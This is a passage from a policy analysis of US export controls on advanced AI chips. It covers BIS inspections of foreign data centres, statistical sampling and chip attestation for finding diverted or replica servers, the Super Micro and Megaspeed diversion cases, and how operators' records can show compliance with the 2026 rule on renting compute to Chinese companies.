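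The operator's own consent was much clearer. Somebody with authority to bind the company had to sign a statement on its letterhead agreeing to on-site reviews by American officials. BIS could also visit before deciding on the application, and it could repeat the inspection requirement in the approval letter. Section 748.15 separately required a validated data centre to open its records on request, including during on-site reviews. BIS said one purpose of the visits was to guard against "misuse and diversion of computing resources".

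A validated data centre had to report to BIS by 15 July on the first half of the year and by 15 January on the second. Each report had to include, as appropriate, the current inventory of controlled items, when they had arrived and who had received them, how the data centre was using its computing power, and a list of current customers with a description of their use. Companies in the general programme did not have to file these reports, but firms that reexported goods to them had to report once a year.

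With these reports, an inspector could check the racks against an inventory and the billing records against a customer list. But the reports were slow. If the Shanghai company had rented its 8,000 chips throughout January, BIS might not have learned of it until July. By then the company would no longer have been a customer, and although the report had to cover the whole half-year, section 748.15 did not clearly require the operator to name former tenants.

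The rule was also vague about whether officials could see operating logs. An operator had to submit its logging plan and let officials review the records behind its reports, but section 748.15 did not mention raw logs of jobs, users or network traffic. An inspector would have had a strong argument for seeing them, since a description of tenants' use is difficult to verify without them. The approval letter was the obvious place to settle the point.

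A company that refused a review risked suspension or loss of its status, in whole or in part. If it lost the status, deliveries to it would require individual licences. BIS has removed members of the wider programme, and it published some removals in December 2024 in the same set of rules as its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

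The conditions on the data centre would also lapse if BIS stopped requiring a licence for the chips in that country, regardless of the company's conduct. BIS would then keep only the right to review the records of earlier shipments.

### What survived the rule of November 2026

In January 2025, three months after the programme's launch, the AI Diffusion Rule split the data-centre authorisation into a universal version for companies from the United States and close allies, and a national version for companies from other eligible countries. It also added baseline security obligations due to apply from 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. These obligations had little practical effect because BIS never enforced the rule.

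In November 2026, BIS withdrew the worldwide licence requirement along with what it called "other regulatory changes". Morrison Foerster describes this as a repeal of most of the rule, including several licence exceptions and the control on AI model weights (the numerical values a model learns in training). BIS kept an exception for manufacturing advanced chips and the worldwide reach of its provision on foreign-made chips.

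The October 2024 programme came from a separate, earlier rule, so repealing the January 2025 changes most likely restores its original form, with on-site reviews and half-yearly reports, and removes the universal and national versions. However, BIS does not mention the programme in its summary of the November rule, so an operator should confirm the current wording of section 748.15 before relying on it. If the original wording applies, the programme is now open to more countries than in 2024. Exports of AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil all need licences, and these countries are outside Group D:5, so the operator near Johor Bahru could apply.

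The data-centre form has probably never been used. BIS expected about ten applications when it launched the programme. The membership list it published at the time contained eleven companies, ten in China and one in India, all with general authorisations. There is no clear public evidence that BIS has admitted a data centre since then.

### The routes compared

An officer may be able to use several of these routes for the same visit. The table shows what each would provide on its own.

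| Route | Who agrees | What officials may inspect | Operating logs | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host government's agreement | The government | Whatever the two governments settle, if the operator also cooperates | Only if the agreement covers them | Possible tighter licensing for the country |
| Voluntary cooperation | The operator | Whatever it chooses to show | At the operator's discretion, within its contracts and local law | An "unverified" rating and closer scrutiny of later orders |
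| Record-keeping duty under part 762 | Nobody: the duty comes from American law | Documents on the controlled transaction, normally for five years | Generally not, unless a licence or other authorisation adds them | A possible penalty, which BIS may struggle to enforce abroad |
| End-user statement | The buyer that signs it | Whatever the buyer has promised; some statements include no visit | Only if the statement covers them | Possible loss of the licence or later supplies |
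| Licence condition | The exporter or operator that accepts the licence | The premises, goods and records named in the condition | Yes, if BIS includes them | Breach of the licence, with possible revocation and penalties |
| Data-centre Validated End-User status, on the terms of October 2024 | The operator, after its government has given assurances | Premises, inventory, delivery records, customer list and descriptions of use | Not expressly, though the approval letter could include them | Suspension or loss of the status |

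## Verifying that the chips are there

An official with permission to enter the data centre near Johor Bahru still has to determine whether the 1,000 declared servers are there. Inspectors compare a list with the machines in the racks, and they can reach the wrong answer if the list is out of date or some of the machines are fake.

### The inspection step by step

Avellar and Grunewald describe a procedure that BIS could carry out itself or leave to independent auditors. Before using auditors, BIS would have to set up a system for accrediting them, because none exists.

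Before the visit, the company sends the inspectors its export licence, end-use statement, shipping and receiving logs, and an inventory with serial numbers. It also sends a rack map, which shows where each server is in the halls, and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. The inspectors can then decide before they arrive which servers to examine. If they don't reveal their choice until they are in the building, the company won't know which servers to prepare.

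In the data hall, the inspectors count the machines, read the serial numbers of a random sample and compare both with what the company or its supplier reported to BIS. They also look through the operator's equipment database. If the rack map places a sampled server in rack 52, they find its slot there and read the label. If the slot is empty or holds a different server, they ask why and look for a record of the move.

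The label on the case identifies the server but not the eight chips inside it. The chips sit under heat sinks, and the operator would normally have to shut the server down before anybody could look at them. Software can report the chips' serial numbers while the server runs, but the operator controls that software. An inspector who reads only labels therefore assumes that nobody has removed the chips.

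The inspectors photograph the equipment, with the time and place embedded in each picture, and take screenshots of the matching inventory records. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep this material in an online database, linked to the facility's record. This would help close the gaps in BIS's files that the May 2026 audit found. The inspectors then write a report with the serial numbers they verified, any discrepancies, the company's explanations and their own recommendations. BIS can consult this report when the company next applies for a licence.

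A count is valid only for the day inspectors make it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose installing security cameras after the first count so that declared chips cannot leave unnoticed. But they were writing about agreements between governments, and agreeing to one BIS visit does not commit a company to permanent cameras. Repeated visits are simpler but expensive, and Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports.

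### Why shipment records are not an inventory

Inspectors need to know what should be in a data centre to find out what is missing. BIS has licence applications and export filings, which give quantities and end users. But these records are a running total of what companies have shipped over the years, and BIS does not subtract servers that later leave the data centre.

Suppose the Malaysian company received 1,000 servers in 2025 and another 200 in 2026. It sold 100 to a firm in Kuala Lumpur, which required no licence, and sent ten for repair. BIS's records would add up to 1,200 servers, while an honest inventory would list 1,090. An inspector who expected 1,200 would suspect the company of diverting 110 servers that it could account for.

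The records can also undercount chips, because a server shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia may never appear in American export filings, and before November 2026 there was often no licence application either.

Ordinary maintenance gradually makes a list of serial numbers inaccurate. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a site with 8,000 chips would replace about 36 a year.

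A usable list has to combine the supplier's record of the serial number of every chip it delivered with the operator's record of every sale, move and repair since. Data centres with Validated End-User status had to report their inventory twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS extend this requirement to other data centres. Without such a list, inspectors can still notice a large discrepancy. If they know a company bought many thousands of chips but its only building has room for a few hundred, they have good reason to investigate further.

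### How many servers to check

Inspectors don't have to read all 1,000 labels. Let *f* be the share of listed servers that are missing, and let the inspectors pick *n* servers from the list at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of being a server that is present. The chance that all *n* are present is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one missing server is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

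If 5 percent of the servers are missing, 59 checks give inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing server. If only 1 percent are missing, inspectors need 299 checks for the same chance. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for 95 percent confidence is 3 divided by the fraction of servers missing.

The formula slightly understates the chance of detection at a small site, because inspectors do not pick the same server twice. With ten servers missing out of 1,000, they need 258 checks instead of 299. If a check takes five minutes, 59 checks take about five hours and 299 take about 25 hours, or three working days. One pair of inspectors could rule out a large loss in a day but would need most of a week to rule out a small one and write up the results.

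The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips hardly depends on the size of the site. This is convenient for inspectors but can mislead them, because 1 percent is 80 chips at a site with 8,000 and 1,000 chips at a site with 100,000. Inspectors would need about 3,700 checks to detect a loss of 80 chips among 100,000. BIS therefore has to decide how many missing chips would matter before it decides how many to check.

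The arithmetic also depends on how the inspectors choose:

- They have to draw the sample from the list of what should be there. If they pick from the machines standing in the racks, they will never pick one that is missing.
- They have to choose at random themselves. A guide who leads them to a convenient row can make any sample worthless.
- They should normally sample servers and not chips, since a company that diverts chips will probably ship whole servers. Reading the numbers of 56 chips in seven servers amounts to only seven checks, and the chance of finding a 5 percent loss is then about 30 percent.

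One missing server does not prove diversion, because it may be at a repair shop or in another hall. The inspectors have to trace it through the paperwork or go and look for it.

### When a server is not genuine

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a missing server. They will recognise an empty slot, but they may not recognise a replica with the right serial number on it. Let *q* be the chance that a check on a false item reveals it as false. The chance of detection becomes:

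1 − (1 − *qf*)^*n*

With 5 percent of the servers replaced by replicas, the results are as follows.

| Chance of recognising a replica (*q*) | Chance of detection with 59 checks | Checks needed for 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 119 |
| 0.1 | 26% | 598 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 5,990 |
| 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

If *q* is 0.01, the inspectors would need more checks than there are servers in the building. In practice they would need even more, because the formula treats the checks as independent. Replicas from one source probably look alike, so an inspector who accepts the first is likely to accept the rest. Another hundred checks of the same kind would therefore add almost no evidence, but one check of a better kind might be conclusive.

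### The Super Micro indictment

Prosecutors in New York have alleged a deception of this sort. In March 2026, the Justice Department announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the server builder Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who managed its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*).

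According to the indictment, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, and presented itself as the end user. The defendants and their associates allegedly sent many of them on to China without a licence. They allegedly diverted at least $510 million worth of servers between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

Prosecutors allege that the group displayed thousands of non-working replicas where the company was supposed to be storing its purchases. They say the group placed replicas in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro's own staff in August 2025, then reused some of them when the Commerce Department came to carry out a post-shipment verification. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, dates the Commerce Department's visit to December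 2025. The Justice Department describes the second display as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not state whether it succeeded.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

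If the allegations are true, nearly all the servers in the warehouse were replicas, so *f* was close to 1 and sample size did not matter. Inspectors could have picked any machine, if they had a test that could tell a replica from a working server. Using a warehouse made testing difficult, because servers in storage are switched off and often still in boxes.

The indictment also alleges that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases, which made it appear that the customer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. But the customer's claims might have looked doubtful even without a visit. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites reports that a Bangkok firm called OBON received the servers. He notes that they would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in a country with only a few hundred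 megawatts in total.

### Tests that a replica would fail

The simplest improvement is for inspectors to insist on seeing the servers work. They can choose a machine and ask the operator to switch it on, list its chips and run a short calculation. Avellar and Grunewald likewise advise inspectors to test whether equipment is operational and to check labels for signs of tampering. If servers are still in boxes, inspectors can have some of them opened and connected, or return after the company has installed them. Until then, BIS would do better to record the check as incomplete than as favourable.

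Inspectors can use electricity consumption to check the whole site. The 1,000 servers in the example need about ten megawatts at full load, so a meter reading near zero would be very suspicious. But if only 5 percent were replicas, the difference would be half a megawatt, which idle machines could explain. Wasil, Reed and colleagues similarly expect coarse energy measurements to reveal only large violations (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024).

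Attestation is a stronger test of an individual chip. Modern AI chips each contain a unique private key that they can use to prove their identity. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key. The computer then checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has certified for that chip. A replica would fail because it has no valid key, and so would a recording of an earlier answer, because the random number is different each time.

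This test brings *q* close to 1 for the chips tested, but each chip must be powered on. The inspectors must also make sure that the answer comes from the machine in front of them rather than one elsewhere, which is easiest with a direct connection. They need the manufacturer's record of which chips it put in which server. Without it, they can confirm that a chip is genuine but not that it is the one BIS is looking for. If a tenant has rented the whole machine, the operator may have to interrupt the tenant's work.

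Attestation also depends on protecting the private key. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem for chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. An extracted key could also deceive an on-site inspector into believing that an absent chip was present. But extracting keys from hundreds of chips would be far harder than copying their serial numbers.

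Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first and then confirming with attestation, which takes more time. Inspectors at Johor Bahru might read 299 labels and then test 59 of those servers at random. If 1 percent of the servers were missing, the inspectors would have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the problem. They would have about the same chance if 5 percent were replicas.

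Inspectors should also check who is showing them round. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend comparing the credentials of everyone present with the names the company submitted beforehand. This takes a few minutes and makes it harder for somebody with a stake in the sale to steer the visit.

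### Nvidia's visits to its customers

Companies that sell AI chips do their own inspections. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up in China* relays reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to investigate how its products were diverted. Officials wanted large distributors, including Dell and Super Micro, to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia.

A manufacturer has some advantages over BIS. Its engineers know the equipment, it can look up serial numbers in its own records, and the customer wants to stay on good terms with it. Its visit is a commercial matter, so the host government has less reason to object. But a manufacturer may lose a large customer if it finds a violation, and manufacturers do not normally publish their methods or results.

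The best-known example is Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Grunewald reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed servers.

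With 37 percent of the chips unaccounted for, seven random picks from a complete list would have had a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. It was much harder to establish where the other 50,000 were. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more Megaspeed warehouses, but did not say how many it found there. In October 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one", according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026).

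A second round of visits can close a gap of that size only if the inspectors record serial numbers at every site. Otherwise they may count the same machine twice if the customer moves it to another building between visits. Storage on this scale would also need explaining, because 50,000 chips were worth about $1.7 billion at the average price of Megaspeed's purchases, and a rental company earns nothing from chips in boxes. Megaspeed may have been waiting for space or electricity, but an inspector should have asked to see the contracts for them.

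Huang gave senators more detail in early December 2026, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). He said Nvidia's teams had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found no evidence of diversion. But some equipment was still in boxes, and Megaspeed appeared unwilling to let the team inspect part of it. Nvidia's counsel then halted shipments, which was a sensible response to an incomplete check and faster than BIS could usually manage.

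Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list of blocked customers in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators asked for records of Nvidia's sales to the company. But *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a report that Nvidia sold Megaspeed more than $800 million worth of chips after blocking it. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for imports.

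Evidence has also come from China. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) describes an Nvidia rack in a Shanghai data centre linked to a former Megaspeed executive. Gigabyte, which built the rack, is investigating. If it obtains the serial number, it may be able to trace the rack to the first buyer, which would be more informative than another visit to Malaysia. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. Huang told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any, though Deutscher reports that he now accepts that some Nvidia chips have reached China.

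These events make it hard to rely on Nvidia's assurances alone. After the Super Micro charges, senators argued in a letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Banking Committee, that Nvidia's duty to examine its customers "cannot be waived or outsourced".

Nvidia will now require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its monitoring software, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports in *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* that Megaspeed has announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. BIS could make that audit more credible by choosing which serial numbers to check and having the auditors switch on the machines.

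## Verifying who uses the computing power

Even if the auditors find all of Megaspeed's chips, their count will not show which companies used them. For most of the time that Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese firms, American export controls barely restricted such rentals. On 19 November 2026 BIS added section 744.24 to the EAR, which requires a licence for the larger rentals. To enforce this requirement, BIS has to establish how much computing power a data centre provides and who ultimately receives it.

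### What section 744.24 requires

A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. According to BIS, access may be direct or indirect, so the rule still applies when a Chinese company rents through a reseller. BIS reviews applications case by case.

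Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter must have this knowledge at the time of the transaction. The firm also points out that the EAR's *de minimis* rules do not exempt a covered American chip that a foreign company has built into its own server. Those rules usually place a foreign-made product outside American jurisdiction if it has only a small share of controlled American content, but the chip stays covered under section 744.24.

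The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on a large Chinese tenant after the chips have arrived. BIS treats this change of use as a transfer, and whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, needs a licence even if they took no part in the original export.

Operators that already had such tenants must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, when the 90-day period ends, so one that applies in January may still be waiting for an answer at the deadline. Those without a licence "face future export restrictions". It is unclear from this wording whether BIS would treat the operator as having broken the law or would only refuse it more chips.

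BIS exempts commercial recommender systems because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security.

BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so some details may change.

In its summary of the rule, BIS mentions due diligence on customers but not on-site inspections, outside audits or a duty to keep operating logs. However, the rule amends part 762 of the EAR, on record-keeping, so an operator should read the new wording before deleting any logs. BIS can also add such duties to individual licences. In its January rule on H200 sales to China, BIS (2026) made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition.

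### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS regulates the rental of computing power through its controls on chips. Section 744.24 requires a licence for the export, reexport or transfer of hardware, so BIS does not have to argue that a Chinese company's connection to a Malaysian server is itself an export. That argument would have been awkward because BIS had issued opinions in 2009 and 2014 that cloud computing capacity was not subject to the EAR.

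The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS directly regulate remote access to computing power when that access endangers American national security or foreign policy. Michael Lawler introduced the bill in the House in April 2025, and David McCormick introduced a Senate version that December. The House passed it in January 2026, but according to Avellar and Grunewald, it was still before Congress in July. BIS acted without waiting for the bill, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

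The bill would make the most difference for servers that are already abroad. BIS clearly has power to attach conditions to a new shipment. But for a server that an operator bought lawfully without a licence, BIS relies on the view that a new tenant amounts to a transfer, which an operator could challenge in an American court. If Congress passed the bill, BIS would no longer need to rely on that view.

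Papers published earlier in 2026 may be out of date on this point. Avellar and Grunewald, who describe the law as it stood in July, write that the EAR do not directly regulate cloud access, so they present several checks on tenants as preparation for restrictions that BIS might adopt later. BIS has since adopted a restriction. The checks are still useful, but the restriction measures computing power differently from the main calculation in their proposed audit.

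### Counting chips against the threshold

BIS sets the threshold at 12,000,000 in aggregate TPP. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and multiplying 1,979 by the bit length gives a TPP of about 15,832. The result is the same for 16-bit operations, because the chip performs about half as many. At that TPP, the smallest rental that exceeds the threshold is 758 H100s, which total 12,000,656. If each chip had twice the H100's TPP, 379 would exceed it.

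With eight chips per server, 95 of the 1,000 servers near Johor Bahru would together exceed the threshold. They would draw a little under one megawatt, less than a tenth of the power at which BIS's May 2025 guidance advised extra scrutiny of a data centre.

Suppose the operator rents 700 H100s to a company in Shanghai. These total 11,082,400 TPP, so the operator needs no licence. It then rents another 100 to a company in Singapore with its own address, directors and contract. If the Singapore company is a subsidiary of the Shanghai one, its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, and the two rentals count together. The total is then 12,665,600 TPP and the operator needs a licence, though it could easily have missed the ownership link.

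The rule is less clear on whether two unrelated Chinese companies that rent 400 chips each would be counted together. BIS's background to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" from a D:5 country or Macau, which suggests a separate count for each company. BIS's summary and Morrison Foerster both refer to "companies", which suggests one count for all of them. The firm calls how the rule adds up computing power a key issue for public comment. Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator would count all such tenants together.

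The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", which are sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Johor Bahru and 400 in a linked data centre in Singapore, the total is again 12,665,600. If the sites are not linked, each counts separately at 6,332,800.

A Chinese company could therefore try to rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centres. It would have trouble training one large model on them, because that normally requires fast connections between the chips. It could still run finished models for its users or train many small ones. If the company connected the sites itself, BIS and the operators might disagree about whether the sites were now linked, and an operator might not know about the other nine.

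### What the operator's records can prove

Inspectors who want to reconstruct the rental to the Shanghai company and its subsidiary could ask for six kinds of record.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rental contract | Who signed, how many chips they ordered and for how long | Whether the tenant used them itself or rented them on |
| Ownership file | The tenant's declared owners, ultimate parent and headquarters | Owners who hide behind other people or companies |
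| Allocation log | Which account had which machines, and when | Who controlled the account |
| Bills and payments | How many chip-hours the operator charged for, and who paid | Use that the operator did not bill |
| Power readings | Whether machines were busy or idle | Who used them and for what |
| Network records | Where connections appeared to come from and how much data moved | The user's real location, if the traffic passed through another country |

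The ownership file matters most for the 100 chips in Singapore. For high-risk chip sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that companies collect a customer's registration number, corporate structure, shareholding percentages, executives and ultimate owners, then compare the names with American sanctions and export control lists. A data centre could ask its tenants for the same documents.

BIS also expects due diligence to cover partial and indirect ownership, so it is broader than the licence test. If a Chinese fund owned 20 percent of a company whose ultimate parent was Japanese, the operator should record the fund in its file, but the stake alone would not normally bring the company under the licence requirement. A Chinese founder or an office in Shenzhen would not normally do so either.

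Bills can reveal a connection that the ownership file omits. Over 30 days, 700 chips in continuous use amount to 504,000 chip-hours and 800 amount to 576,000. If the Shanghai company pays for all 576,000 but its contract covers only 700 chips, inspectors have good reason to ask why it is paying for the other 100. They can use the payment to decide which corporate records to look up, but it does not prove that the Shanghai company owns the Singapore company, since one business may pay on behalf of another.

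Allocation logs may contain similar clues, such as two supposedly separate customers starting and stopping work together, reading the same stored data or running one job across both sets of machines. The logs also show the largest number of chips that the customers held at once, which may not be clear from a monthly bill. A bill for 360,000 chip-hours could be for 500 chips for a whole month or 1,000 chips for half of it, and only the rental of 1,000 exceeds the threshold.

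Site-wide power readings are poor evidence of the extra 100 chips. Those chips would draw about 125 kilowatts, a little over 1 percent of the power of a ten-megawatt site, and ordinary changes in workload could easily conceal that. Readings for individual racks are more useful, because a rack that draws full power for three weeks is in use even if the operator has declared it idle.

The location a tenant connects from does not prove whether the tenant is Chinese. A Malaysian company may have engineers in Shanghai, and a Chinese company may connect from Singapore. Network records are better evidence of whether two data centres are linked, since heavy, regular traffic between them would be hard to explain if they worked separately.

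### Testing the records during a visit

An operator's records may agree with each other because the same person prepared them all. Inspectors can test the records against the machines by choosing servers at random, finding each one in the allocation log and asking the operator to demonstrate which account is using it. If an undeclared tenant had 95 of a hall's 1,000 servers, a sample of 30 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

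This works only while the tenant is there. Operators usually know when inspectors are coming, so inspectors should also pick several past dates and ask for the allocation log, bills and rack power readings for each. An operator can invent a customer list fairly easily, but would find it much harder to invent detailed records from several systems that match for a date chosen on the morning of the visit.

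Inspectors can also compare the computing time the operator accounts for with the total the building can provide. In a 30-day month, 8,000 chips provide 5.76 million chip-hours. Renting 758 chips for the whole month uses 545,760 of them, or about 9.5 percent. If named customers account for 95 percent of the available hours, an unrecorded rental above the threshold cannot have lasted the whole month. If they account for only 80 percent, the remaining hours could cover two such rentals, and inspectors need evidence that the remaining machines were idle.

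A full set of accounts does not rule out shorter rentals. An undeclared tenant could take 3,000 chips for three days and use only 216,000 chip-hours, less than 4 percent of the month's total. Inspectors need daily or hourly records to find a rental like that.

### Cumulative computation and why BIS counts capacity

Avellar and Grunewald call a systematic version of this work a compute provisioning audit. They define it as a check on how much computation a cloud provider has supplied to each customer over a period. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. For each customer, the provider would calculate:

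Computation = peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches. If the Shanghai company rented 8,000 H100s for 30 days, the peak rate would be about 10^15 operations per second for each chip in 16-bit arithmetic. Assuming 40 percent utilisation, the result is:

10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 8,000 ≈ 8.3 × 10^24 operations

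The provider would gather its allocation logs, bills and any readings of utilisation or power. It would then apply the formula, add up each customer's jobs and check the totals against the chip-hours it had billed. Twice a year it would report the results to BIS or an accredited auditor. If it could not measure utilisation, it could assume a standard figure or estimate one from power consumption. The figure it chooses can change the result a lot. At 20 percent utilisation, the same rental comes to only 4.1 × 10^24 operations.

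In this scheme, the cloud provider performs every step of the calculation itself, so the accuracy of the report depends on the provider's honesty. Outside auditors would be most useful for checking whether the report omits any customers. Avellar and Grunewald consider the method relatively invasive and suggest limiting it to large customers in high-risk countries.

Section 744.24 counts capacity instead, meaning how much computing power a tenant can use at one time. The two measures can give very different results for H100s, again at 40 percent utilisation:

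| Rental | Capacity in TPP | Above the threshold | Cumulative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 chips for 30 days | 126,656,000 | Yes | 8.3 × 10^24 |
| 800 chips for one day | 12,665,600 | Yes | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 757 chips for 317 days | 11,984,824 | No | 8.3 × 10^24 |

A tenant with 757 chips can do as much computation in ten and a half months as the Shanghai company does in one. The operator needs no licence for that tenant, but does need one for a tenant that uses 800 chips to do one three-hundredth as much computation.

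BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from reaching a level of computing power that can train or run advanced models, and capacity is a reasonable measure of that. Capacity is also much more practical to use, because a licence has to come before the chips change hands or are put to a different use. At that point nobody can know how much computation the tenant will do, but the operator knows how many chips it is about to provide and the total processing performance (TPP) of each one. Inspectors also do not have to argue with tenants about utilisation afterwards.

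Cumulative totals are still worth collecting, because they reveal long rentals just below the threshold. BIS could require them as a condition of a licence, for example if it allowed a Chinese tenant a limited amount of computation.

### Identity from metadata, purpose from the workload

Inspectors can do all the checks described so far with metadata, which are records about a job, such as the account, the machines and the running time. Metadata do not include the tenant's data, programs or models. Inspectors do not need to read a tenant's files if they only want to determine whether companies from D:5 countries or Macau have more than 12,000,000 TPP.

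The recommender exception makes verification harder. A Chinese shopping company with 2,000 H100s would far exceed the threshold, but if it uses the chips only to recommend products to its customers, the operator does not need a licence. An inspector can confirm from contracts and allocation logs that the tenant sells goods online, but not whether it is using the chips to recommend products or to train a general language model.

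Comparing a tenant's declared use with its line of business would catch implausible claims, such as a bakery saying it needs 2,000 chips for drug discovery. It would not help much with a large online retailer or social media company, which may well both run a recommender and train language models.

Patterns of use offer some evidence of what a data centre's chips are being used for. A system that recommends products to shoppers tends to be busy when people shop and quiet at night, whereas a training run can keep thousands of chips working steadily for weeks. But a retailer also has to train its recommendation system, and a language model that answers customers' questions may be busiest during the same shopping hours. To be confident, somebody would have to examine the program or the data, which raises serious problems of confidentiality.

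Mixed use is also hard to verify. Suppose the retailer says that 1,500 of its 2,000 chips run the recommender and 500 do other work. If BIS accepted that only the 500 counted, the total would be 7,916,000 TPP and the operator would need no licence. The inspectors would then have to verify the split throughout the rental, but the tenant can change it at any time with a few commands. Job names in the log may indicate which chips did what, but the tenant chooses those names.

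Military uses pose the same problem but need fewer chips. Avellar and Grunewald warn that some of the most worrying work, including on weapons of mass destruction, may not require an exceptional amount of computation. A military laboratory could use 50 chips through an ordinary-looking company and stay well below the threshold. Inspectors are unlikely to find it by counting chips, and would need intelligence about the customer or access to the work.

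### False owners, encryption and missing logs

A determined tenant is most likely to lie about who it is. It can set up a company in Singapore with local directors, while the real owner controls it through a private agreement that appears in no register. The operator's file, contract and bills would then accurately record the company as the customer without revealing who controls it. Random checks on servers would not help, because inspectors would trace each server to the same company.

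Software that searches corporate records can find some of these links, but Avellar and Grunewald note that it depends on complete and current data. They describe such checks as useful before a sale but unsuitable for continuous monitoring. A rental can last for years, and a Chinese company may buy the tenant during that time. Since section 744.24 covers later changes of use, the operator would be wise to check ownership again at every renewal and to include a contract term requiring tenants to report a change of parent company.

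Checking whether the tenant's business makes sense may also help. If a two-year-old company with six employees rents $30 million worth of computing power, inspectors should ask where the money comes from and who uses the results. BIS's broad definition of knowledge gives operators a reason to ask the same questions. Independent auditors could check whether operators asked them, as Avellar and Grunewald propose for chip exporters.

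An operator also sees only its own share of a tenant's activity. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud providers exchange information about suspicious customers, as American banks do to detect fraud. This could reveal that accounts at ten data centres have the same owner. The threshold as written might not cover those accounts together if the sites were not linked, but BIS would at least learn how common it was to spread accounts this way.

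A tenant can encrypt its stored data and network traffic, and some recent chips can protect data from the operator even while they process it. The operator can still apply the threshold, because it knows which machines it has assigned, for how long, and how much power they draw. But encryption hides the purpose of the work. If a tenant relies on the recommender exception and refuses to show anybody what it runs, an operator could reasonably decide to count all of the tenant's chips towards the threshold.

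Missing logs are a more ordinary problem. Data centres produce huge volumes of technical records, and operators have little commercial reason to keep them once customers have paid. An inspector who asks about a rental from 18 months ago may find a contract and an invoice but no allocation log. A missing log does not prove that anyone destroyed evidence. Without it, inspectors may be able to establish who paid and for how many chip-hours, but not the largest number of chips in use at once, which the licence depends on.

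Other companies may hold part of the missing evidence. A bank has records of payments, an electricity supplier has meter readings, and a network company may know how much data left the building. None of these records can replace an allocation log, and BIS would often need the host country's help to obtain them. Saving a daily summary from the start is much easier. It would list each account, the number and type of its chips, the hours of use and the tenant's ultimate parent company. For a site with a few hundred tenants, several years of these summaries would fit on a laptop.

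## The objection from judicial sovereignty

An inspector must enter a data centre to check the operator's racks and logs, and many governments hold that foreign officials need their permission to enter. They appeal to judicial sovereignty, a state's claim that only its own authorities, or others with its consent, may investigate and enforce law on its territory.

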